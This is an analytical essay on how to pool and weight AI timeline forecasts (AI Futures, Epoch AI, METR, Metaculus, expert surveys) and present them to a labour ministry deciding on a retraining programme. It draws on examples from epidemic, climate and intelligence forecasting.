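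The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI research as AI takes it over. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and after that improves itself. The inputs include the growth of computing power and research staff, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how quickly AI's research taste improves. The model's date for the "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, also depends on how capable such an AI must be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates this by extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do, its "uplift" (how many times faster it makes programmers), and the leading company's revenue. Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results.

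Uplift gets the most weight, and a simplified version needs only three inputs. If uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

months = D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That is log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
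|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | September 2028 |
| Uplift today of only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |

The authors then adjusted the full model's output by judgement. These were their final dates, all assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

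| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who use the same model and much of the same evidence disagree by more than two years at the median and by forty years at the 90% mark. Anyone who cites "the model's date" is citing only one of their forecasts.

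In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's 1.7-times speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone that comes after the automated coder, became February 2027. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 reached that speed-up, so the date describes the model's most extreme runs. Also requiring a 1.2-times speed-up in May gave a later date. Simple extrapolations that leave out most or all of the feedback from automation gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

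METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures model to eight. One of the 33, which sets whether each doubling of task length gets easier or harder, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model leaves out task length. It assumes that if AI has automated a fraction f of research tasks and people do the rest, human labour goes 1 / (1 − f) times as far, which is twice as far at 50% and a hundred times as far at 99%. The date it predicts depends most on how fast the returns to software research diminish and how much extra capability each further step of automation takes.

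That model took about 15 hours to build, and its inputs are educated guesses. It also uses the framework of the AI Futures model, so the two don't provide independent support for early dates.

### Epoch AI's weighted pools

Epoch AI's review is still the most complete attempt to pool models, though every forecast in it is now out of date. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely its assumptions were to be accurate, and each human forecast by how well calibrated they thought its source was. The weights below are averages.

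| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Count of insights still needed | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Emulating a whole brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
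| **Models, linear pool** | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Samotsvety, a team of strong forecasters | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| **Human forecasts, logarithmic pool** | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

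Epoch AI used the linear pool for the models because it treated them as rival theories, and the logarithmic pool for the human forecasts because those are already all-things-considered judgments.

The two medians are 44 years apart, and the difference in pooling formulas explains almost none of that gap. With the rounded figures in the table, switching the model forecasts from a linear to a logarithmic pool lowers their combined chance by 2050 from 29% to 24% and leaves the chance by 2100 at 51%. Epoch AI's linear pool gives 27% and 54% because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast. For the human forecasts, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 57% by 2050.

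Most of the gap comes from heavy tails: some models put a large share of their probability centuries away. The three models based on long-run history have 47% of the weight and give only 15–21% by 2100. For the pool to reach 50%, the other two models have to reach a weighted average of about 77%, which takes most of the century. Without the three long-run models, the median would be about 2053, which would remove about 36 of the 44 years in the gap.

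Epoch AI warns that the result depends even more on the pooling method than on the weights. The weighted median of the five models falls between 2052 and 2064, but an average of their median dates falls after 2100.

The pooled forecast also depends heavily on the weights. One respondent gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The linear pool gives about 41% by 2050 with the first respondent's weights and about 16% with the second's.

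The weights also add up to 1, which leaves no chance that all five models are wrong. An analyst who gave that a 20% chance and used the human forecasts' 57% in that case would get 33% by 2050 instead of 27%.

Since then, computing power and algorithms have improved faster than the compute-based models assumed. Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model adds the automation of AI research to the brain-based estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that it originally gave 2040 for AGI and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Epoch's GATE model gives 2034. The Metaculus median was 2039 in the review and is now November 2030. By contrast, six more years of failure lower the semi-informative prior only from 1/364 a year to 1/370 in the example above. A prior like that was a reasonable starting point when AI could do little, but it can't account for what AI has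 learned to do since, and 0.28 would be hard to defend today.

### Averaging outputs or pooling inputs

An analyst can average the models' answers, or ask experts for the inputs, pool those and run one model. Suppose two experts use the same simple model, in which the number of years until AI arrives equals the extra computing it needs, in powers of ten, divided by the powers of ten that computing grows each year. Expert A thinks AI needs 10⁶ times more computing than today and that computing grows tenfold a year, so AI arrives in 6 years, at the start of 2033. Expert B thinks AI needs 10¹² times more and that computing grows tenfold every two years, so AI arrives in 24 years, in 2051.

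Averaging the inputs gives 9 powers of ten needed and 0.75 gained per year, which means 12 years, or 2039. A third option is to run the model many times, drawing each input at random from A or B. This gives 2033 a quarter of the time, 2039 half the time and 2051 a quarter of the time.

| Method | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two outputs | 50% | 50% |
| Draw each input separately from A or B | 25% | 75% |
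| Run the model once on the average inputs | 0% | 100% |

Neither expert gave 2039 any chance. Pooling inputs makes sense when the experts' answers to the two questions are unrelated, for instance when a chip analyst knows about growth and a neuroscientist knows about brains. Pooling misleads when one theory lies behind both answers, because it then produces combinations that nobody believes. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* argues that real forecasters who accepted a lower computing requirement would probably forecast more spending as well.

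Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested this method by putting the 2022 tournament participants' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's Direct Approach model. The model works like biological anchors but estimates the computing requirement from how AI performance has improved with computing power.

| | Epoch's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
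|---|---|---|---|
| Model's median for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| The group's direct forecast for 2070 | – | 16% | 3.75% |

The last two rows are far apart partly because they describe different events. The model estimates when AI will perform a transformative task at human level, while the direct question was about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. If the events were the same, the superforecasters could give the model at most a 7% chance of being right, since 3.75 / 53 ≈ 0.07. They either rejected the model or had not noticed what their own inputs implied, which is a good reason for analysts to ask for both direct forecasts and model inputs.

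Analysts can check forecasts of a model's inputs sooner than the date the model produces. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in 2022. The superforecasters' range for growth in spending was 6–11% a year, while Epoch's was 34–91%. Nobody can score the date 2065 yet, but an analyst could have seen within months that the spending forecasts behind it were too low.

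The pooled inputs may not be the ones that matter. Nobody asked the tournament's participants how much computing transformative AI requires, which affects the date more than anything else. With Cotra's distribution for that requirement, the participants' other inputs move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Another commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* reports that a distribution they find reasonable gives a median of about 2030, even with all of Cotra's other inputs. The Direct Approach has a similar weakness. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, one input describes how quickly trained judges can tell human text from a model's. Its values come from an internal poll, and the middle 70% range from 9.84 to 290.

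### Treating a model as evidence

The remaining approach is to start from a human forecast and adjust it using a model's output. The AI Futures model's developers use their model this way, since none of them adopts its output unchanged.

The ministry can do this using odds. The analyst estimates how much more often a model like this one would give such an early date if the event were going to happen by 2030 than if it weren't. If the answer is twice as often, the odds double and the pooled forecast rises from 28% to 44%, as in the earlier example of new evidence. A second model that borrows its structure and data from the first might get a factor of only 1.2, which would raise the forecast to 48%. If the forecasters in the pool have already read both reports, each factor should be close to 1.

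A model's revision history helps to set the factor. Between April and December 2025, changes to the AI Futures Project's model moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more of the change in the group's views to better modelling than to new evidence. One change accounted for software research getting harder over time, which the earlier version had accidentally left out, and another fixed a bug. Kokotajlo's 80% range in August 2026 was just over three years wide, so changes to the model had moved the date by as much as his stated uncertainty. A model that can be wrong by that much will often produce early dates in worlds where AI arrives late, so a factor of 2 is probably generous.

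Human adjustment doesn't necessarily improve a model's forecast. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland set his own median at 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he was still glad he had, and he again set his forecast later than the model's. Three months afterwards, he and his colleagues expected a system more advanced than a superhuman coder in 2027. If that newer forecast is right, his earlier adjustment was in the wrong direction.

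An official can't audit a factor that exists only in the analyst's head, so the analyst should publish the starting forecast, the factor and the reason for it.

### Epidemics and climate

Other fields have combined models for longer and can score the forecasts against outcomes. In the Covid pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts of US deaths to a shared hub, which combined them into an ensemble. The hub first averaged the models' quantiles, then switched to the median in July 2020 because a single absurd forecast could distort the average. *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that only two-thirds of the models beat a naive baseline, while the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead, and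 AI forecasts look years ahead.

*Comparing Human and Model-Based Forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse et al., 2022) tested a small crowd of researchers and volunteers against the hub's ensemble of models. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. A likely reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which is easy to model, whereas cases depend on behaviour and new rules, which people read about in the news. For AI, this suggests relying on models for what follows mechanically from computing power and on people for how companies and governments will react.

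Climate scientists have argued for years about "model democracy", the practice of weighting every model equally. Reto Knutti questioned it in *The End of Model Democracy?* (2010), because models differ in quality and many share code. The dispute intensified with the latest generation of models. Zelinka and colleagues (2020) found that estimates of the long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across 27 models, ten of which exceeded 4.5°C. Weighting the models equally would give a 37% chance of warming above 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also drew on historical records and physics, judged 2.5–4°C likely, with a best estimate of 3°C.

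Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula in 2017 that replaces equal votes:

weight of model i ∝ exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

D is a model's distance from past observations, S is its distance from each other model, and the two σ values set how strictly to penalise poor fit and similarity. A good fit raises the numerator, and near-copies raise the denominator. If three models fit equally well and two are almost identical, those two get 25% of the weight each and the third gets 50%.

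Giving models equal weight is reasonable because, as Weigel and colleagues (2010) showed, weights that don't reflect real skill can reduce accuracy more than the right weights would improve it. Skill at reproducing the past climate also may not carry over to the future.

We can already apply the bottom half of the formula to AI models, because anyone can read that METR's model builds on the AI Futures model and that the Direct Approach resembles biological anchors. The top half needs observations. There are no past arrivals of AGI to compare these models with, but we can measure the cost of the largest training run and the speed-up of AI research now. A model that predicts these wrongly should lose weight long before the date it forecasts for AGI.

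## Whether to give policymakers a single number

The labour ministry has three forecasts (5%, 20% and 60%) and a pooled figure of 28%, which other defensible weights would move to between 22% and 37%. Its analysts must decide whether to send the minister the 28%, the three separate forecasts, or a few scenarios without probabilities. Many specialists advise against sending a single number, and the main official reports on AI avoid giving one for the biggest questions.

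### The search for bin Laden

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the debate from journalists' accounts. The CIA officer who led the search put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Most estimates were near 80%, and a few were 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the figures gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50/50. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television (WUSF, 2014).

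Friedman and Zeckhauser think there was a logical way to combine the figures. Suppose one urn holds 40 red marbles in a hundred and another holds 80, and you draw from one without knowing which. The chance of drawing red is 60%. Anyone who acts as if it were lower is giving the first urn extra weight for no reason. If the 80% figure seems twice as credible as the 40% one, the combined estimate is 67%. On this view, a range always implies a single figure.

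The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above the president's 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser would go higher, because the lowest figure came from a "Red Team" told to argue the sceptical case. Without that figure, the average is 78%. Their 69% also counts each figure once, although most people were near 80%, and they don't discuss that choice.

Averaging made sense here because the advisers shared their evidence. Morell said, "We are all looking at the same things." When analysts hold different evidence, the average can be badly wrong. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the formula for multiplying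 odds gives 84%, while the average is 35%.

A single probability doesn't tell a president whether to wait for more intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to add an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move within a set time. They describe three situations in which the chance is 70% today:

| What might arrive within a month | Possible estimates at the end of the month | Standard deviation of the change |
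|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 8 points |
| Mostly confirming evidence | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five), 0% (one in twenty) | 20 points |
| Possible proof either way | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50%), 0% (15%) | 32 points |

The possible estimates average 70% in every row, as they must for a consistent forecaster. But waiting is worth much more in the third situation than in the first, and in 2011 it was risky because bin Laden might have noticed the surveillance. The usual labels of low, medium or high confidence don't show how much waiting is worth, because analysts can have low confidence in an estimate and also know that nothing more will turn up.

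The urn argument has a gap. Replacing "between 40% and 80%" with 60% requires judging the two ends equally credible, and an official who has no idea how credible they are hasn't made that judgement. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2012) raises a similar doubt about whether probabilities can express everything experts are unsure of. Some methods of choosing under a range of probabilities don't use the midpoint, but they require a judgement about how cautious to be.

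### Experts with different theories

A long-standing objection to averaging comes from climate research. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk illustrates the problem. It had equal numbers of concerned participants and sceptics, whose median forecasts of catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. The average of those medians, weighted by group size, is 10%. With five concerned participants and seventeen sceptics it would be 4.6%, although nothing about AI would have changed.

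Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also generally prefers to show the range of expert judgement, as he explains in a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He picks experts to cover every major school of thought, so the number of panelists who hold each view carries no information. He also says that when experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. The earlier example, in which one source expected AI by 2033 and another after 2050, had this problem.

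This objection works against weighting theories by how many forecasters hold them, but not against a pool that weights each theory by how likely it is to be true, because someone who has examined the theories chooses those weights. It does mean that the analyst has to say who chose the weights and defend them.

If the minister sees only the separate forecasts, she still weights them implicitly when she decides. Starting the retraining programme after reading "5%, 20% and 60%" implies that the third source deserves more than 37% of the weight, the point at which the advice changes, and not starting it implies a lower weight. She may not know that she has taken a position, and others can't question the weight because it isn't written down.

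But the minister's decision shows only whether she puts the probability above or below 37%, so this reply doesn't justify reporting the pooled figure more precisely than the decision requires.

Morgan also warns that analysts should never feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model, one in which doubling the input doesn't double the output. Suppose existing courses can retrain 4% of office workers a year, and two equally likely theories imply that AI will displace 2% and 10% of them a year. The courses have enough places under the first theory and fall short by six percentage points under the second, so the expected shortfall is three points. Averaging the displacement rates first gives 6%, which implies a shortfall of only two points.

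The linear pool keeps both possibilities, a 50% chance of 2% and a 50% chance of 10%, and gives the correct three points. Morgan's rule is therefore right for averaged values, averaged quantiles, and several inputs that analysts pool separately, but too strict for a linear pool of one input.

A mean can also hide a split into two camps. If all three of the ministry's sources had given 28%, the pool would be the same as it is now, and Friedman and Zeckhauser's reasoning implies that the minister should make the same choice today in either case. But when the sources hold rival theories, evidence for one theory could move the pool close to 5% or 60%. The analyst can report this possible shift as responsiveness next to the single figure, which keeps the split visible.

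Averaging also tempts advisers to exaggerate. In a group of four, an adviser who believes the probability is 75% can raise the average by five points by saying 95%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that the CIA team leader may have done something like this. But they argue that advisers exaggerate anyway, and that a colleague who assigns weights can give less weight to those who do. This works better in an office where people know one another than for published AI forecasts, whose makers an analyst may never have met.

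### Averages of best guesses

Roger Cooke, who developed the classical model, raises a different objection in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026). He examined several decades of expert forecasts from different fields and found that the errors in single best guesses have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are fairly common. When he simulated averages of such forecasts, outliers kept disrupting them, so they might never stabilize. Adding more experts, or more diverse ones, made the results worse.

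Averaging more forecasts does not always make the result more accurate, because one extreme forecast can dominate the average. If errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a standard fat-tailed distribution, the average of a hundred errors is spread exactly as widely as a single error. Suppose four people expect an AI event in 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2040, and a fifth says the year 10,000. The average is the year 3627. The lowest and highest computing estimates in Cotra's report, 10²⁴ and 10⁵² calculations, average 5 × 10⁵¹, so the lower one has almost no effect on the result.

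The median date in the first example is 2035, and adding a fifth answer of 2060 would not change it. Medians therefore avoid the instability, but they don't correct an error that most forecasters share. Cooke thinks pooling best guesses is unlikely to work well in such cases, whatever the method.

His remedy is to ask experts for full probability distributions and pool those. In his data, adding experts and increasing diversity then improved the panel's accuracy. Part of the reason is that a probability must lie between 0 and 100%, so one extreme forecast can't shift the average as far as an extreme date can. If five sources are weighted equally, adding a sixth with the same weight can move the pooled chance of an event by 2030 by at most 17 points.

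Cooke's result is therefore a good argument against averaging the dates that company leaders and independent forecasters give in interviews, but it doesn't apply to the ministry's 28%. Similarly, Friedman and Zeckhauser would merge several probabilities of one event, but they would never reduce a range of possible outcomes, such as how many nuclear weapons a country has, to one value. So an analyst can defend "a 28% chance by 2030" much more easily than "AI will arrive in 2041".

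### Estimates of extinction risk

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), reject numbers for the largest question. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI.
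- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a model of technology and government.
- **Judgement and a track record.** In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and even their upper quartile was only 1%.

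They also think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do. A ban on open models, for instance, would harm the companies that publish them, and "forecasters said 3%" would be a weak explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle which group to trust, because scores barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

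Those figures are too high for a fair comparison because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, differences in difficulty cancel out, and about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those need to concern events with a chance below 1%. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since few if any forecasters have a scored record of a thousand such events.

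Leaving out numbers also has a drawback, because people interpret words for probability differently. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on common words. The lowest probability that "likely" could mean varied by a factor of about ten thousand between members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but "negligible" is also a judgement about probability, and a less precise one than a number.

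They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that uncertainty should apply to this claim too. If nobody can forecast the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can forecast that a policy would raise it.

Another advantage of numbers is that people can watch them change. On 15 December 2021 the Metaculus crowd gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% on 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. One question is little evidence of accuracy, but an official following it would have seen the danger growing, which a phrase repeated from week to week doesn't show. This advantage is smaller for extinction because, although forecasters can revise the number when warning signs appear, nobody will ever score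 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a pooled extinction probability shouldn't go into a cost-benefit calculation. Multiplying billions of lives by 3% gives a total about eight times as large as multiplying them by 0.38%, and the choice between those probabilities depends on which group the organisers happened to ask. Their argument doesn't apply to the labour ministry's question, nor do they claim it does. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, provided that the milestone is meaningful. They don't think this is true of a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agree with the crowd's 96% only because the question is about exam results.

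### How official bodies treat disagreement

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote for governments with guidance from more than a hundred experts. For AI capabilities in 2030 they neither pool forecasts nor give a range of probabilities. They use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published in full in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), and call all four plausible:

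- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can use a computer and the web, but it struggles to learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI does many professional tasks that take a person a month, with only high-level direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or exceeds people at cognitive work, though robots still mostly lag behind.

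Bengio and colleagues call planning for several scenarios "essential" because governments could underestimate AI or overreact to it. They note that researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain particular abilities, that benchmark scores are a poor guide to practical effects, and that there is little evidence on how much AI will speed up AI research. The choice not to give a single probability probably has a political side as well, since it is hard to imagine everyone involved agreeing on one. Daron Acemoglu, Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were all senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

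For narrower quantities, the same report does use pooled numbers. It quotes a survey in which the experts' median forecast was that AI would account for 7.4% of US electricity use at the end of 2030. The difference seems to be that someone can measure electricity use in a known unit on a set date.

A list of scenarios without probabilities goes out of date because it can't show when new evidence has made one of them less likely. The first of the four "plausible" scenarios assumes that AI stays about the same after 2025. Bengio and colleagues put the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability at 20 to 30 minutes. In May 2026, the Mythos preview managed about three hours, at least six times as long, so progress didn't stall after 2025 and the first scenario is now much less likely. The third scenario requires slower progress than it seems to. Going from three hours to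 a working month by the end of 2030 takes one doubling about every ten months, which is slower than the seven-month trend in the report. Software is the easiest case, but a ministry would still be wrong to treat the four scenarios as equally likely today.

The UK's Government Office for Science took a similar approach in 2023, with five scenarios for 2030 that ranged from "AI disappoints" to unpredictable advanced AI, also without probabilities. The scenarios differ in what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. This variety suits their purpose of testing policies against different futures. Any exact combination of five such factors is very unlikely, so a probability for it would be of little use to a minister.

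The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives policymakers a single number only in some cases. In 2021 it gave both a best estimate and a "likely" range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In 2013 it gave only a range, because different lines of evidence disagreed about the best value. It publishes scenarios for future emissions without saying how likely they are, since emissions depend on what its readers, the governments, decide.

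The IPCC also places less confidence in its models' range than their spread alone would suggest. In 2013 it called the range covering the middle 90% of model projections only "likely", which in its vocabulary means at least a 66% chance. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, use the IPCC's treatment of those models to argue that expert judgement should play a central role in local projections too.

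Other bodies routinely ask for numbers. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires expert judgements of probability in all but standard assessments, and lets experts give upper and lower bounds when they can't give a single value. The World Health Organization's 2016 study of food-borne disease used 74 experts on 134 panels, according to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the classical model was a key support for decisions on the island of Montserrat during an eruption that began in 1995 and lasted more than two decades.

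| Question | What the body publishes | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI abilities in 2030 (OECD, Bengio and colleagues) | Four scenarios, no probabilities | Weak evidence and disagreement among experts |
| AI in 2030 (UK) | Five scenarios, no probabilities | Testing policies against different futures |
| AI's share of US electricity use (Bengio and colleagues) | Median of a survey | A measurable quantity |
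| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide (IPCC) | Best estimate and range | Several lines of evidence agree |
| Future emissions (IPCC) | Scenarios, no probabilities | The outcome depends on the readers' choices |
| Food safety (EFSA) | Experts' probabilities or bounds | Well-defined questions and a formal method |

The question of when AI will be able to do most office work doesn't fit neatly into one row of this table. It is a question of fact, like warming, but governments can change the answer by slowing AI down. A pooled figure is easier to defend if it states which policy it assumes, as Lifland and colleagues do when they specify no deliberate slowdown. The same applies to the risk of catastrophe, because a government can't use a low probability as evidence that it doesn't need to act if that probability already assumes governments will act.

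### Scores that combine many questions

Metaculus has gone further than pooling forecasts of one event, with indexes that combine forecasts on many questions into one score between −100 and 100. Whoever creates an index picks the questions, gives each a weight, and decides whether a "yes" raises or lowers the score. The first was the AGI Readiness Index, on how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030.

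A preliminary version came out of a workshop where Metaculus asked each participant which three questions they would put to an oracle about the world just before AGI arrives. The group specified and criticised the questions, and then each person distributed ten points among them. Eight questions remained. Two tied for first place, one about a law on safety policies, outside audits and transparency, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

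The arithmetic is simple if a 50% forecast counts as zero and a certain "yes" or "no" as 100 either way. Take an invented index with three questions:

| Question | Weight | Forecast | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety tests | 5 | 60% | +20 | +100 |
| A law requires outside audits | 3 | 30% | −40 | −120 |
| A major AI accident occurs ("yes" lowers the index) | 2 | 20% | +60 | +120 |

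Dividing the total of 100 by the ten points of weight gives an index of +10. Three good outcomes, each with a 55% chance, would also give +10, although the outlook would be quite different.

The index isn't a probability, so the ministry can't compare it with a threshold such as 30%. It would also rise if parliament passed the audit law, even if the audits turned out to be useless. The second score would go from −40 to +100, and the index from +10 to +52. An official judged by the index would have an incentive to pass weak laws. Metaculus presents indexes as a way to discuss the overall direction of events and invites people to dispute the weights. Indexes suit that purpose, and a fall in the index is a good reason to ask which question's score changed.

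### When one number is defensible

An analyst can defend a single probability when these conditions hold:

- Every source forecasts the event that the decision depends on, under the same assumption about policy.
- The analyst pools probabilities or full distributions, and never best-guess dates.
- The weights state how credible each theory or group is, and a named person has chosen them.
- The separate forecasts appear next to the pooled one whenever they would lead to different decisions.
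- Results due within a year or two could show that the number is wrong.
- Anyone who bears the cost of the decision can read the reasons behind the number.

The ministry's 28% can meet all six. Its note to the minister might give the 28%, the forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, and the range of 22–37% under other weights. It might also include a line on responsiveness, such as a one-in-four chance that next year's evidence on AI abilities will raise the figure to 49% and a three-in-four chance that it will lower it to 21%. Weighted by their chances, those two figures average 28%, so the note is consistent.

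A pooled probability of human extinction fails at least the fifth condition, and usually the third, because nobody chose the weights given to the groups that organisers recruited. For that question, the minister should see each group's median, the assumptions on which the groups differ, and the early warning signs that both groups would take seriously.

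## From the combined forecast to a policy choice

Whether a pooled probability of 28% justifies a retraining programme depends on what the programme costs and what it would prevent. Suppose it costs C now and averts a loss L if AI can do most office work by 2030. If the labour ministry acts, it pays C whatever happens. If it waits, its expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is cheaper when

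p > C / L

Weather forecasters have used this rule since at least the 1970s, and Tammet and colleagues use it to decide when a person should check an AI system's answer.

### When the formula changes the decision

The three forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60% gave four pooled figures, depending on the formula. Suppose the loss would be $10 billion, and the ministry is considering either a programme that costs $1.5 billion or one that costs $2.5 billion.

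| Formula | Pooled probability | C/L = 0.15 | C/L = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 28% | Act | Act |
| Logarithmic pool | 21% | Act | Wait |
| Median | 20% | Act | Wait |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 1.5 | 12% | Wait | Wait |

The ministry would reject the cheaper programme only if it used the extremized figure, and would start the more expensive one only if it used the linear pool. If the programme cost less than $1.2 billion or more than $2.8 billion, all four formulas would lead to the same decision. An official should therefore roughly estimate C and L before choosing a formula.

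If the analyst extremized away from a base rate of 10% instead of 50%, the 12% would become 30%, which is high enough to justify either programme.

Using the wrong formula costs the ministry money only when the right probability and the one it used fall on opposite sides of C/L. The expected cost is then the gap between the right probability and C/L, multiplied by L. If 28% is right and the ministry uses 21%, it wrongly rejects the $2.5 billion programme and loses about $0.3 billion on average. If it uses 12%, it also wrongly rejects the $1.5 billion programme, at an average cost of about $1.3 billion.

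Tammet and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. When two sources had independent evidence, averaging the probabilities led to about 10% more avoidable expense than the correct formula at C/L = 0.2. At C/L = 0.5 the formulas did equally well, because the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and multiplied odds all exceed 50% exactly when the two forecasts sum to more than 100%.

The rule needs adjusting when a programme does some good even if the event never happens. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected support for retraining, worth up to $25,000 a year for each displaced worker, to raise the share of US adults in the labour force in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points, or by one point if AI progress is rapid. Suppose a gain of 0.6 points would justify the cost, and treat the 0.5 as the gain without rapid progress. The ministry gains 0.5 points in any case, so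 the expected extra gain from rapid progress must be at least 0.1 points. Rapid progress adds 0.5 points, so the correct threshold is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. Dividing 0.6 by 1 would give 60%, which is too high because it ignores the gain without rapid progress.

### Weighting the losses instead of the probabilities

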